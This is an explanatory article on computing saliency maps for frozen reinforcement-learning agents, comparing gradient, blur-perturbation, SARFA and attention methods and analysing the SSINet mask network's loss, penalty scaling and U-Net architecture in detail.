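# Saliency maps for frozen reinforcement learning agents from a separately trained mask network

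## Saliency maps for agents that cannot be altered

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation and takes an action, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. When the observations are images, the agent is usually a deep neural network, and people can't tell directly from its weights why it took a particular action. A saliency map, an image that scores each input pixel by its importance to the agent's output, offers a partial explanation. Methods for computing saliency maps differ in what they require of the agent. One method trains a second network to hide as much of the image as possible without changing the agent or the actions it chooses.

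### A car that steers from a camera image

Duckietown is a driving simulator in which a small car follows loops of road. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to keep the car in its lane. The agents take in one colour image of 120 by 160 pixels, or 57,600 numbers, and output a forward speed and a steering angle. The reward rises as the car gets closer to the centre line of its lane and as its heading aligns with the lane's direction.

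The policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. Here the rule is the neural network as a whole. Formally, a policy $\pi$ assigns to each state $s$ (for the car, each image) a probability distribution over actions. The return is the total reward that the agent collects from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

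where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Nothing in that aim obliges the network to use the lane markings, as opposed to, say, a strip of grass that happens to run beside the road on the training map.

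A frozen agent is a trained agent whose weights and structure stay fixed while someone explains it. A saliency map for one frame from the car's camera contains 19,200 scores, one per pixel. High scores would fit the task if they were on the lane markings, but on the grass they would be a reason to distrust the car on any other road.

A mask is a grid of numbers from 0 to 1 that are multiplied with the image, pixel by pixel. A 1 keeps the pixel, a 0 turns it black, and values in between darken it. A mask can serve as a saliency map. Its advantage over bare scores is that the masked image can be fed to the agent to see whether the steering changes.

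### Why the agent has to stay as it is

It would often be easier to build a new agent designed to be explained than to explain an existing one, but the new agent is a different agent, even if it is trained by exactly the same recipe. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) trained each of their designs from ten random seeds on Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels. On the game Bigfish, their plain attention-based design earned a mean return of 11.32 on unseen levels, with a standard error of 2.14. Over ten runs, that implies a standard deviation of nearly 7, so agents trained by the same recipe differed widely in how well they played. On Fruitbot, the ten runs scored similarly (mean 30.07, standard error 0.21), but agents with equal scores may still rely on different pixels.

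If a car has left the road, an investigator needs to explain the network that was driving, and a saliency map from a retrained version may reflect behavior that the original never had. An outside auditor may have only the finished model and be unable to retrain it without the simulator, the reward function or the budget for millions of training steps. The auditor may have the network's weights or may only be able to send in images and read the resulting actions, and this access determines which kinds of saliency map are possible.

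### Gradients and blurred patches

The method that takes the least computation requires access to the network's weights. Let $f(x)$ be one output of the network, such as the steering angle, for an input image $x$. The derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as pixel $i$ changes. Backpropagation, which also computes the updates during training, computes this derivative for all pixels together, so a complete map for one output takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The car has two outputs, speed and steering, so separate maps for them take two backward passes.

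A gradient map shows only how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in each pixel. Dimming a lane marking very slightly may not change the steering, even though removing the marking would send the car off the road, and the gradient captures only the effect of the slight dimming. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) add in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the pixel change that moves the output fastest is often physically meaningless, such as a faint speckle that no camera or game would produce, and that the resulting maps are hard for people to read. Gradient maps are still used, and in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) applied them to game agents trained at several image resolutions. They take the maps to suggest that agents with finer images depend on more tightly localised regions.

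Perturbation methods replace the infinitesimal change with a visible one: alter part of the image, run the agent again, and measure how far its output has moved. What to put in place of the altered part is a real question. A grey square removes information, but it also adds edges and a colour that were not there before. Greydanus and colleagues use a local blur instead. For a frame $I_t$ and a location $(i,j)$ they compute

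$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-w_{ij})+A(I_t)\odot w_{ij}$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a copy of the frame under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $w_{ij}$ is a smooth bump of blending weights around $(i,j)$ with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Near $(i,j)$ the frame is blurred, and further away it is untouched. If the ball in the game Pong sits at that spot, the blur smears it out and its position becomes uncertain. The score is

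$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the network's raw scores for the actions, before their conversion into probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with only the latest one blurred. An agent with a memory therefore keeps its true memory of earlier frames. The same formula with the network's estimate of future reward in place of $\pi_u$ gives a second map, for the value estimate.

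The method needs access only to these outputs, not to the weights, but it needs many forward passes. Atari frames are usually 84 by 84 pixels, a format that Trumpp and colleagues trace to a 2013 implementation whose graphics code expected square images. Scoring every pixel would take 7,056 blurred frames. Greydanus and colleagues score only every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the result. An 84 by 84 frame then needs 289 blurred frames, from 17 positions across and 17 down, plus one pass on the original for comparison, or 290 passes per map. Their own frames measured 80 by 80, which gives 257 passes, and the car's image would take 769. At 290 passes per frame, an episode of 2,000 frames takes 580,000. A graphics processor can run these in large batches, so the number is not prohibitive, but skipping pixels lowers the map's resolution. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps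 for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes the same construction, in which bilinear interpolation stretches a small temporary map to the size of the frame. Shi and colleagues object that a Gaussian blur does not capture the shape of a feature and so leaves the map coarse.

There is decent evidence that the maps can show what an agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames, with brightness encoding a strong expert agent's most probable action. They trained one set of agents on these frames to predict the expert's actions, and a control set on frames with random hint pixels. Both sets reached human scores or better, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps revealed a difference between them in all three games. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and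 asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who picked the control agent was 35.5% without the maps and 58.1% with them.

Hint pixels are an easy case, however, because a small patch held the answer by itself. Blurring one patch at a time underrates a feature when another part of the image provides the same information. If either of two lane markings is enough to steer by, blurring one has little effect. Blurring also leaves a uniform surface such as empty asphalt unchanged, so the map cannot show that the agent drives on because nothing is in the way. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* that perturbation maps in general cannot reveal decisions that rest on something absent from the frame.

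### Scoring the chosen action against the others

The blur score adds up changes over all actions, but the person reading the map usually wants to know about the action the agent took. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse, so a score based on the overall change marks it as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the chosen one, so the pawn also gets a high score even though it explains nothing about the trap.

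Their remedy, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), works on Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the return that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $s'$ the state after the perturbation. To measure specificity, SARFA converts the Q-values into shares that sum to 1 and takes the loss in the share of $\hat a$:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

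To measure relevance, it leaves $\hat a$ out, computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between these shares after and before the perturbation. The two measures then combine as a harmonic mean:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

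Suppose three actions have Q-values 2, 1 and 0, and the agent takes the first, whose share is 0.67. A perturbation that lowers all three values by 1 leaves the shares unchanged, so $\Delta p=0$ and the score is 0, as it should be for the white queen. Lowering only the chosen action's value, from 2 to 0, cuts its share to 0.21 and leaves the other two in proportion, so $K=1$ and the score is 0.62. Raising the third action's value from 0 to 3 instead, roughly the case of the pawn, cuts the chosen action's share almost as much, to 0.24, but $D_{KL}$ is 0.83, so $K$ falls to 0.55 and the score is 0.48. SARFA therefore cancels a uniform change, but in this example it only discounts a change in the rival actions.

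Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players of club to expert strength, who each saw fifteen puzzles. Players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map, 72.41% with SARFA's map and 40.84% with a map from the blur method's formula. With a third kind of map, which scores a piece by the drop in the chosen move's Q-value alone, they solved 24.60%. (The paper describes this third kind as marginally better than no map, which is inconsistent with its own figures.) Players evidently do worse with a bad map than with none. The study measures how useful a map is as a hint to someone looking for the right move, not whether it correctly shows what the engine's choice depended on.

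SARFA is a scoring rule and does not specify how to perturb the input. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* notes that SARFA's inventors used the blur for Atari and removed pieces elsewhere. On Atari, SARFA therefore needs the same hundreds of passes per frame as the blur. It also needs a Q-value for every action on a finite list, which a chess engine or an Atari agent can supply. The car's network cannot, because it outputs one steering angle from a continuous range and so has no list of actions to sum over.

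### Attention and masks that come with the agent

The methods so far compute a map from outside the agent, but an agent can also be designed to produce one as it acts. Mott and colleagues did this for Atari with an attention mechanism. A convolutional network with a memory turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations, each with a "key" and a "value", both lists of numbers. A second recurrent network, which chooses the actions, produces four queries. The agent compares each query with all the keys, converts the 540 matches into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Visual information reaches the action-choosing network only through these four sums, so a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The researchers checked this on four games by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, and the scores stayed about the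 same. Over 57 games, the agents reached a median of 407.1% of human performance, against 284.5% for a comparable network without attention.

That is better justification than blurring provides, but it applies only to agents built with this attention mechanism. The attention weights come from keys and queries learned together with the rest of the network. Adding them to an agent of another design requires retraining, which is why Shi and colleagues rule out this family of methods for existing agents. The retrained agent may also depend on different things than the original. When Mott and colleagues applied the blur method to their ordinary agent and their attention agent in Ms. Pac-Man, the maps for the choice of action had a similar overall structure, but the maps for the value estimate differed. The ordinary agent's estimate depended mostly on the score display, while the attention agent's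 depended mostly on the paths ahead through the maze.

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) trains a mask together with the policy to help agents cope with distractions such as a video playing in the background. The mask comes from the Masker, a small network of three convolutional layers placed in front of the agent, which adds about 0.2% to the number of parameters. The Masker has no training objective of its own and learns from the error of the critic, the part of the agent that predicts returns. If the mask hides something that the prediction needs, the error grows. Such masks look closer to what a frozen agent needs, since they too multiply the image by numbers between 0 and 1, but here the policy acts on masked images from the first step of training and adapts to them. The finished mask therefore describes what the policy and the Masker need together.

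Another mismatch is how Grooten and colleagues define a distraction. They call a pixel a distraction if its value can change arbitrarily without affecting the *optimal* policy, but a frozen agent may be far from optimal. If the car steers by the grass, an explanation has to keep the grass visible, even if grass is irrelevant to good driving, whereas a MaDi-style mask succeeds when it removes the grass.

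Horsch and colleagues move the masking further inside the agent, to its attention weights. Their network samples a yes-or-no mask for each weight and is penalised when the share of open paths from input to output departs from a target, which is 5% by default. Adding up the attention that reaches each part of the image then gives a map. This masking has a large effect on behaviour. On unseen levels of the game Dodgeball, the plain attention agent had a mean return of 3.85, the same agent with a MaDi-style mask on its input 4.86, and the new design 10.95. That improvement is the aim for someone who wants a better agent, but a map of the new agent does not explain the plain one. On an unseen Dodgeball level, parts of what the input-masked agent used did not look meaningful to the researchers, who conclude that the masking network had failed to generalise. Any method that computes masks with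 an ordinary network could have the same problem.

### A second network beside the frozen agent

A separate mask network can produce saliency maps for an agent that must not be altered. Researchers run the frozen agent, record the images it receives and the actions it takes, and train the mask network on this data. For each image, the network produces a mask, and the frozen agent acts on the masked image. Training changes only the mask network's weights and rewards masks that are small and preserve the agent's original action. The self-supervised interpretable network (SSINet) of Shi and colleagues works this way, and they report sharper maps than they got from gradients or blurring.

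Training the mask network by gradient descent requires access to the agent's weights, not only its outputs, because error signals have to pass back through the agent. It also requires a set of images like those the agent encounters. Once the network is trained, explaining a new frame takes one pass through it, compared with 290 passes for the blur method. This is called amortised explanation, because the work of training one network serves many inputs and replaces a new search for each. Because the mask covers the whole image, the method also tests how the agent responds to everything hidden at once, which hiding one patch at a time does not.

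Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain and how. He counts 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. By his definitions, a separately trained mask network explains single actions, since each mask concerns the action on one image. It is a feature-importance method, and most such methods use saliency maps, which restricts them to agents that take images. It is also post-hoc, meaning that it explains the agent after training, rather than intrinsic, which would require a policy designed to be interpretable.

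In its policy-level group, Saulières's survey lists 34 works that train a second model on a finished agent in a different way. Their second model is a surrogate, such as a decision tree or a short program, that imitates the agent in a form people can read. The explanation describes the surrogate, so it holds for the original agent only as far as the two agree. With a mask network, the original agent still computes every action, and the second network only controls how much of the image reaches it.

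## The objective: the same actions from as few pixels as possible

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a frozen agent used, so there are no correct masks to train a mask network on. Shi and colleagues instead define a good mask by its effect on the agent. Their definition requires two properties, both of which can be computed from images and the agent's outputs.

Behaviour resemblance is the requirement that the agent act on the masked image as it acts on the full image. Let $f$ be the frozen agent, $s_t$ the image at step $t$ of an episode that the agent played, and $f_{exp}$ the mask network. The masked state is the image multiplied by its mask, and the agent's output on it should be close to the original output at every step:

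$$\tilde s_t=f_{exp}(s_t)\odot s_t,\qquad f(\tilde s_t)\approx f(s_t)\quad (t=1,\dots,T)$$

Minimum region retaining is the requirement that the mask keep as little of the image as possible. Shi and colleagues measure a mask's size by its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Mask entries lie between 0 and 1, so the norm is their sum. A mask with 500 entries of 1 and the rest 0 has a norm of 500, and so does a mask with 1,000 entries of 0.5 and the rest 0.

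### The loss

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tfrac12\left\lVert \pi_m(s_i)-\pi_e(s_i)\right\rVert_2^2+\alpha\left\lVert f^{\theta}_{exp}(s_i)\right\rVert_1\right)$$

$N$ is the number of images in a training batch, 32 in the paper. $\pi_e(s_i)$ is the output of the expert policy, which is the agent given the full image, and $\pi_m(s_i)$ is the output of the mask policy, which is the same agent given the masked state. The double bars with a 2 denote the sum of squared differences over all outputs. $\theta$ denotes the adjustable weights of the mask network, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalizes keeping a pixel.

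The car's speed and steering outputs each lie between −1 and 1. If the expert policy steers at 0.30 and the mask policy at 0.20, and their speed outputs are equal, the action term is half of $0.1^2$, or 0.005.

An Atari agent outputs a probability for each action, and the loss does not always match what a viewer would call "the same action". If the mask swaps the probabilities of two actions at 0.51 and 0.49, the most probable action changes, but the action term is only 0.0004. The action term is much larger, at 0.084, when the mask lowers the top action's probability from 0.99 to 0.70, even though the agent's choice stays the same. Like the blur score, the loss also counts changes in the probabilities of actions that the agent did not choose.

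A useful saliency map requires both terms, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With the action term alone, a mask of all ones would be optimal, because the masked image would equal the original and the difference would be exactly 0. The map would then mark every pixel as important. Other masks might also reach 0, but nothing in the loss would make them better than all ones. If the loss had only the size term, the best mask would be all zeros, and the agent would always receive a black image.

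The target in the action term is the agent's own action, whether or not that action is good. So Shi and colleagues count an agent as interpretable even when it acts badly, as long as the explanation gives the real reasons for its actions.

### Where the objective comes from

Researchers on image classifiers worked out most of this objective three years earlier. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the part of a picture most responsible for a classifier's verdict, and described two games. Let $f_c$ be the classifier's score for class $c$ (say, "robin") and $\Phi(x;m)$ the picture $x$ with the parts that mask $m$ hides replaced by something uninformative. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal brings the score down:

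$$\min_m\;\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score up:

$$\min_m\;\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1-f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

Here $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\alpha$. Replacing the goal of keeping the class score high with that of keeping the action unchanged turns the preservation game into SSINet's loss. Fong and Vedaldi mostly used the deletion game. They had no mask network and optimized each picture's mask separately with 300 steps of gradient descent.

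In parallel work, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) named the two targets in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In their example, a photograph of several seals, the sufficient region contains only part of one seal's face and some whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier is over 90% confident. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence for all the seals.

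They wanted one mask $m$ that would do well on both counts, and their loss has four terms:

$$-\log f_c(\Phi(x;m))+\lambda_{out}\,f_c(\Phi(x;1-m))^{p}+\lambda_{size}\,\overline{m}+\lambda_{TV}\,TV(m)$$

The first term is small when the classifier still recognises the object in the kept region. The second applies the inverted mask, $1-m$, and is small when the classifier no longer recognises the object in what remains. The exponent $p$ is fixed, at 0.3 in Dabkowski and Gal's ImageNet experiments. $\overline{m}$ is the average mask entry, and the total variation $TV$ sums the squared differences between neighbouring entries, which penalises ragged masks. Dabkowski and Gal then trained a network on 250,000 photographs to output such masks in a single pass, and SSINet derives directly from this amortised version.

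Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, wrote the whole family in one formula. For a classifier $F$, an image $x$ and its label $y$, the mask minimises

$$\lambda_{out}L_{out}\big(F(x\odot(1-m)),y\big)+\lambda_{in}L_{in}\big(F(x\odot m),y\big)+R(m)$$

The masked-in loss $L_{in}$ applies to the kept region and corresponds to sufficiency. The masked-out loss $L_{out}$ applies to the rest of the image and corresponds to destruction. The regulariser $R(m)$ combines an $L_1$ penalty with total variation. SSINet is the special case where $\lambda_{out}=0$, $L_{in}$ is the squared action difference, and $R$ is the $L_1$ penalty alone.

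| Method | Kept region must suffice | Removing it must change the output | Size penalty | Smoothness penalty | Hidden pixels become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi, deletion game | no | yes | yes | yes | mostly blur |
| Dabkowski and Gal | yes | yes | yes | yes | blur, or a random colour with noise |
| Phang and colleagues, final recipe | yes | yes | yes | yes | zeros |
| SSINet | yes | no | yes | no | zeros (black) |

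### What SSINet leaves out

The largest omission from SSINet's loss is a masked-out term, which would measure how the agent acts when the kept region is hidden and the rest is shown. With an image classifier, a mask that kept only one seal's whiskers would satisfy the loss completely, even though the classifier would still call the picture a seal without them. When two lane markings are redundant, a mask that keeps one has a lower loss than a mask that keeps both. An SSINet mask therefore supports the claim that the kept pixels were enough for the action, but not that the agent would have acted differently without them.

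Some evidence from classifiers suggests that the missing term matters. With a fixed classifier, Phang and colleagues tried a masked-in objective and two masked-out objectives separately. In each case, a box drawn from the mask missed the labelled object in at least 39.7% of images. Combining the masked-in objective with a masked-out one that makes the classifier as uncertain as possible reduced this error to 35.7%. Keeping the entire image gives an error of 50.9%. But the error measures how well a mask matches a box that a person drew around an object, so two masks can have the same error and still differ in how faithfully they show what the classifier used.

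A masked-out term is also harder to define for a car than for a classifier. Once the evidence for "seal" is removed, the classifier should give "seal" a low probability, but there is no obvious target for the steering angle once the evidence for a left turn is removed. An angle of zero is itself an action, and rewarding distance from the original angle would favour masks that make the car swerve when their pixels are removed, whatever the reason. The problem is smaller for discrete actions, because an Atari agent's action probabilities could be pushed towards uniform, much as Phang and colleagues did with class probabilities.

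SSINet also omits the smoothness penalty and the varied filling of hidden pixels, which the earlier researchers added after seeing masks go wrong. When Fong and Vedaldi filled hidden areas with a constant colour, one mask meant to delete a pole drew sharp shapes in the sky instead, and the classifier's score still fell. They found constant colours and noise more prone to this than blur, because both can create hard edges. Multiplying an image by a mask fills the hidden areas with a constant colour, black. Dabkowski and Gal add that a constant colour can itself be evidence, since a green patch may suggest grass, which may suggest a giraffe. They chose the filling at random each time so that their network could not adapt to any one filling.

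Dabkowski and Gal also give the counterargument. A search on a single image can tailor a mask to that image's weak spots, but a network has to produce masks for every image with the same weights, which makes this kind of tailoring hard. They concede that the network could still learn it in theory, and they kept the smoothness penalty. SSINet relies on the network's own regularity instead.

### A policy with three pixels

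A policy small enough to solve by hand shows which pixels the loss keeps. Suppose the policy is linear, with one output and an image of three pixels:

$$a=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3+b$$

The mask multiplies each $x_i$ by $m_i$, so the effect of masking a pixel depends on its contribution to the action, $c_i=w_ix_i$. Fong and Vedaldi make the same point about linear classifiers. The gradient with respect to the image is $w$, which is the same for every image and so can't show which pixels matter in a particular one. The gradient with respect to the mask is $w_ix_i$, which is large only where the weight and the pixel are both large. A black pixel has $x_i=0$, so it contributes nothing here, however large its weight. Shi and colleagues had this problem with the Atari game Tennis, where an important feature is black, so they added a small value to every pixel before masking.

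Let the contributions be 1.0, 0.3 and 0, and ignore any limits on the output. The constant $b$ cancels when the two actions are subtracted, so the loss for this image is

$$L=\tfrac12 d^2+\alpha(m_1+m_2+m_3),\qquad d=1.0\,(1-m_1)+0.3\,(1-m_2)$$

where $d$ is the shortfall, the part of the action that the masked image fails to reproduce. The derivative with respect to one mask entry is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}=-c_i\,d+\alpha$$

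A small increase in $m_i$ reduces the action term at the rate $c_id$, the pixel's marginal benefit, and increases the size term at the rate $\alpha$. Minimising the loss therefore moves $m_i$ towards 1 while $c_id$ exceeds $\alpha$ and towards 0 while it is below $\alpha$. The entry can settle between 0 and 1 only where $c_id$ equals $\alpha$.

With $\alpha=0.04$, the third pixel has no benefit, so $m_3=0$. If the first pixel is fully kept, the shortfall is $0.3(1-m_2)$. The second pixel's benefit equals $\alpha$ when $0.3\times0.3(1-m_2)=0.04$, which gives $m_2=0.56$ and a shortfall of 0.13. The first pixel's benefit is then $1.0\times0.13$, well above 0.04, so it does stay at 1. The best mask is (1, 0.56, 0), with a loss of 0.071. The loss would be 0.080 if both contributing pixels were kept in full, 0.085 if only the first were kept, and 0.120 if all three were kept.

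As $\alpha$ rises, the second pixel fades and then disappears. With $m_2=0$, the shortfall is 0.3 and the pixel's benefit is $0.3\times0.3=0.09$, so $m_2$ stays at 0 once $\alpha$ reaches 0.09. The first pixel stays at 1 until $\alpha=0.3$, then fades too.

| $\alpha$ | Best mask | Masked action (full action 1.30, $b=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | (1, 0.78, 0) | 1.23 |
| 0.04 | (1, 0.56, 0) | 1.17 |
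| 0.09 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | (0.50, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| 1.30 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The masked action differs from the original in every row. When nothing is missing, $d=0$ and every pixel's marginal benefit is 0, so the size term always shrinks the mask slightly. The best mask therefore gives up some accuracy for any positive $\alpha$, and here a small $\alpha$ reduces that loss of accuracy but doesn't eliminate it.

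The same rule holds for a deep network, with the network's sensitivity to the mask entry in place of the fixed contribution. Entry $i$ can remain above 0 only if

$$\big(\pi_e-\pi_m\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \pi_m}{\partial m_i}\;\ge\;\alpha$$

For a network this is a local test, because the sensitivity depends on which other pixels are visible. Two features that matter only in combination, such as a ball and the paddle that has to meet it, may each have no marginal benefit while the other is hidden, so gradient descent could leave both hidden. SSINet also uses one set of weights to produce masks for all images instead of solving for each mask separately, so it only approximates the three-pixel solution that a perfect mask network would output.

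The linear case also shows when the missing masked-out term would matter. With $b=0$, the actions from the kept and hidden parts add up to the full action. If the kept part supplies 1.17 of 1.30, the hidden part supplies only 0.13, so a region that suffices to produce the action is also one whose removal destroys it. A region can have one property without the other only when the network combines features non-additively, as deep networks routinely do. An example is the rule "turn left if either marking bends left".

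### What a value of 0.56 means

In the mask (1, 0.56, 0), the second pixel contributes 23% of the action, which is 30% of the first pixel's contribution, so the value 0.56 does not mean that it is 56% as important as the first. The value also depends on $\alpha$, and halving $\alpha$ would raise it to 0.78 for the same agent and image.

A value of 1 also doesn't measure how much a pixel contributes. If the first pixel contributed 0.31 instead of 1.0, its marginal benefit at the same shortfall would be 0.041, still just above $\alpha$, and its entry would still be 1. Two pixels with contributions of 0.31 and 0.30 would therefore receive 1 and 0.56. The best mask includes the pixels with the largest contributions in full, the next pixel in part, and the rest not at all.

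For a linear policy with one output and no two contributions equal, at most one mask entry can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because such an entry needs $c_i=\alpha/d$ exactly. Deep networks are not linear, but Phang and colleagues found something similar in their trained classifier masks, where most models gave nearly all pixels values close to 0 or 1. Forcing the masks to be strictly binary did not greatly improve how well they located objects, as one would expect if the masks were already nearly binary.

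Intermediate values can have other causes in a deep network. An entry of 0.5 darkens the pixel by half, and a network that relies only on a line being brighter than the road may respond to the dimmed line as it did to the original. The value then measures how far the line can be dimmed before the action changes. An entry may also be intermediate because the mask network could not locate an edge precisely, or because its output is a compromise between the values that suit similar images. The value alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

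Shi and colleagues acknowledge part of this, calling the reading of mask values as relative importance "not strictly verifiable". They propose instead training several mask networks with different values of $\alpha$ and seeing which regions remain as $\alpha$ grows. In the three-pixel policy, this gives the right order, since the second pixel disappears at 0.09 and the first only at 1.3. This ranking is better founded than one based on the values in a single mask, but it requires one training run per value of $\alpha$, and pixels whose contributions cancel can disappear early together even if each contribution is large.

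### How large is alpha?

The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.04. How strong a penalty this is depends on how the size term is computed. An $L_1$ norm is a sum, and the car's mask has 120 by 160, or 19,200, entries, so a mask of all ones has a penalty of $0.04\times19{,}200=768$. The action term is at most 4. It is half the sum of the squared differences in the two outputs, and each output lies between −1 and 1, so masking can change it by at most 2.

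An all-zero mask has no size penalty and an action error of at most 4. Any mask whose entries add up to more than $4/0.04=100$ is therefore worse than a black image, even if it reproduces the action perfectly. A hundred pixels is a 10 by 10 patch, about 0.5% of the frame. The survival rule is even stricter. In the linear picture, if the mask policy steers within 0.1 of the expert policy, a kept pixel would have to contribute 0.4 to the steering on its own, out of a total range of 2, which hardly any pixel in a camera image could do. The masks that Shi and colleagues describe keep the white edge line and the yellow dashed line, which would normally cover more than a hundred pixels.

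So the published masks probably did not come from the loss as printed with $\alpha=0.04$. The program most likely divides the norm by the number of pixels, as such code often does. In *SSINet*, the code Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) released with the paper, the example commands set the penalty to 0.02 for Duckietown and 0.005 for Atari, rather than the paper's 0.04. Lowering the penalty to 0.02 doesn't remove the difficulty, because a black image would still become the better solution once a summed mask exceeded 200 pixels' worth. The instructions don't specify whether the norm is a sum or an average, so averaging remains an inference from the arithmetic.

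The same caution applies to weights printed in other papers in this literature. Dabkowski and Gal do use an average for size, with a weight of 0.001, so keeping the entire image adds 0.001 to the loss. Their smoothness term is a sum with a weight of 10, and by that formula a mask with an edge 100 pixels long would add hundreds. Taken literally, these weights would give the trivial mask of all ones a far lower loss than any useful mask, yet their published masks are sharp and small. The weights that Fong and Vedaldi print are more plausible. Their mask is a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, and at 0.0001 per cell, deleting everything adds about 0.08 to the loss, compared with a class probability of at most 1.

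Phang and colleagues make this balance easier to strike with a rule from earlier work. They apply the penalty on masked-in size only to images that the classifier still gets right after masking, so the penalty doesn't shrink the visible area further when a mask already hides too much. SSINet's loss lacks this condition, and a badly chosen $\alpha$ can make its masks completely black.

If SSINet does average the norm, 0.04 is a moderate penalty. A mask of all ones adds 0.04 to the loss, and a region covering 1% of the frame adds 0.0004. Keeping such a region visible lowers the loss if hiding it would move the steering by more than about 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1, with the rest of the action unchanged. Hiding the whole image lowers the loss only if the agent, shown a black frame, steers within about 0.28 of its original angle at the same speed. That could well happen on a straight road,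 and the best mask would then be close to empty even though the agent was following the lane.

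## The mask network and how it is trained

SSINet produces the mask that the loss scores. Its encoder compresses the image into features, and its decoder expands them into a mask the size of the image. Shi and colleagues take the encoder from the frozen agent, so only the decoder is new.

### One image from camera to action

Let $E$ be the agent's encoder and $g$ the layers that turn its features into an action. On the full image the agent outputs $\pi_e(s)=g(E(s))$. The mask network sends the same features through a decoder $D$ and a squashing function $\sigma$, and the agent then acts on the masked image:

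$$m=\sigma\big(D(E(s))\big),\qquad \pi_m(s)=g\big(E(m\odot s)\big)$$

The encoder appears twice in the second formula because it first processes the full image to help make the mask, then processes the masked image to help choose the action.

In the models that Shi and colleagues released with their code, the encoder is the first half of a U-Net. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced this design in *U-Net* (2015) for biomedical image segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "cell" or "background". Masking also needs one output per pixel. The encoder repeatedly applies two convolutional layers followed by a pooling layer. Each convolutional layer slides 3 by 3 filters over its input, records how strongly each filter responds at each position, and sets negative responses to zero. The responses from one filter form a grid called a feature map. The pooling layer keeps only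 the largest value in every 2 by 2 block of each map, which halves the map's height and width. The number of feature maps doubles at each halving.

Repeated halving shrinks the car's frame from 120 by 160 pixels to 60 by 80, then 30 by 40, then 15 by 20. *U-Net* advises choosing image sizes that are even at every pooling step, which limits this frame to three halvings because 15 is odd. The released commands set "net layers" to 4, which would fit the four resolutions from 120 by 160 down to 15 by 20, although the instructions don't define the setting. At the coarsest resolution, each cell summarises a patch of at least 8 by 8 pixels. Such features can be enough for steering, but a mask drawn from them alone could not follow the edge of a lane marking.

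The decoder is the second half of the U-Net. Each step enlarges the feature maps, halves their number and adds the encoder's maps of the same resolution alongside them. Two more convolutional layers then combine the two sets. The link from encoder to decoder is a skip connection, which *Medical Image Segmentation Review* (2022) defines as a connection that skips over at least one layer. Skip connections let the decoder combine coarse features, which indicate that a marking runs through this part of the road, with fine ones, which locate its edge. The review cites an experiment in which a dense variant of the U-Net generalised better with skip connections than without them. That network learned from correct segmentations, which a mask network does not have, but both must recover fine detail from coarse features.

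A last layer combines the feature maps at each pixel into one number $z$, and the sigmoid function turns it into a mask value:

$$m=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

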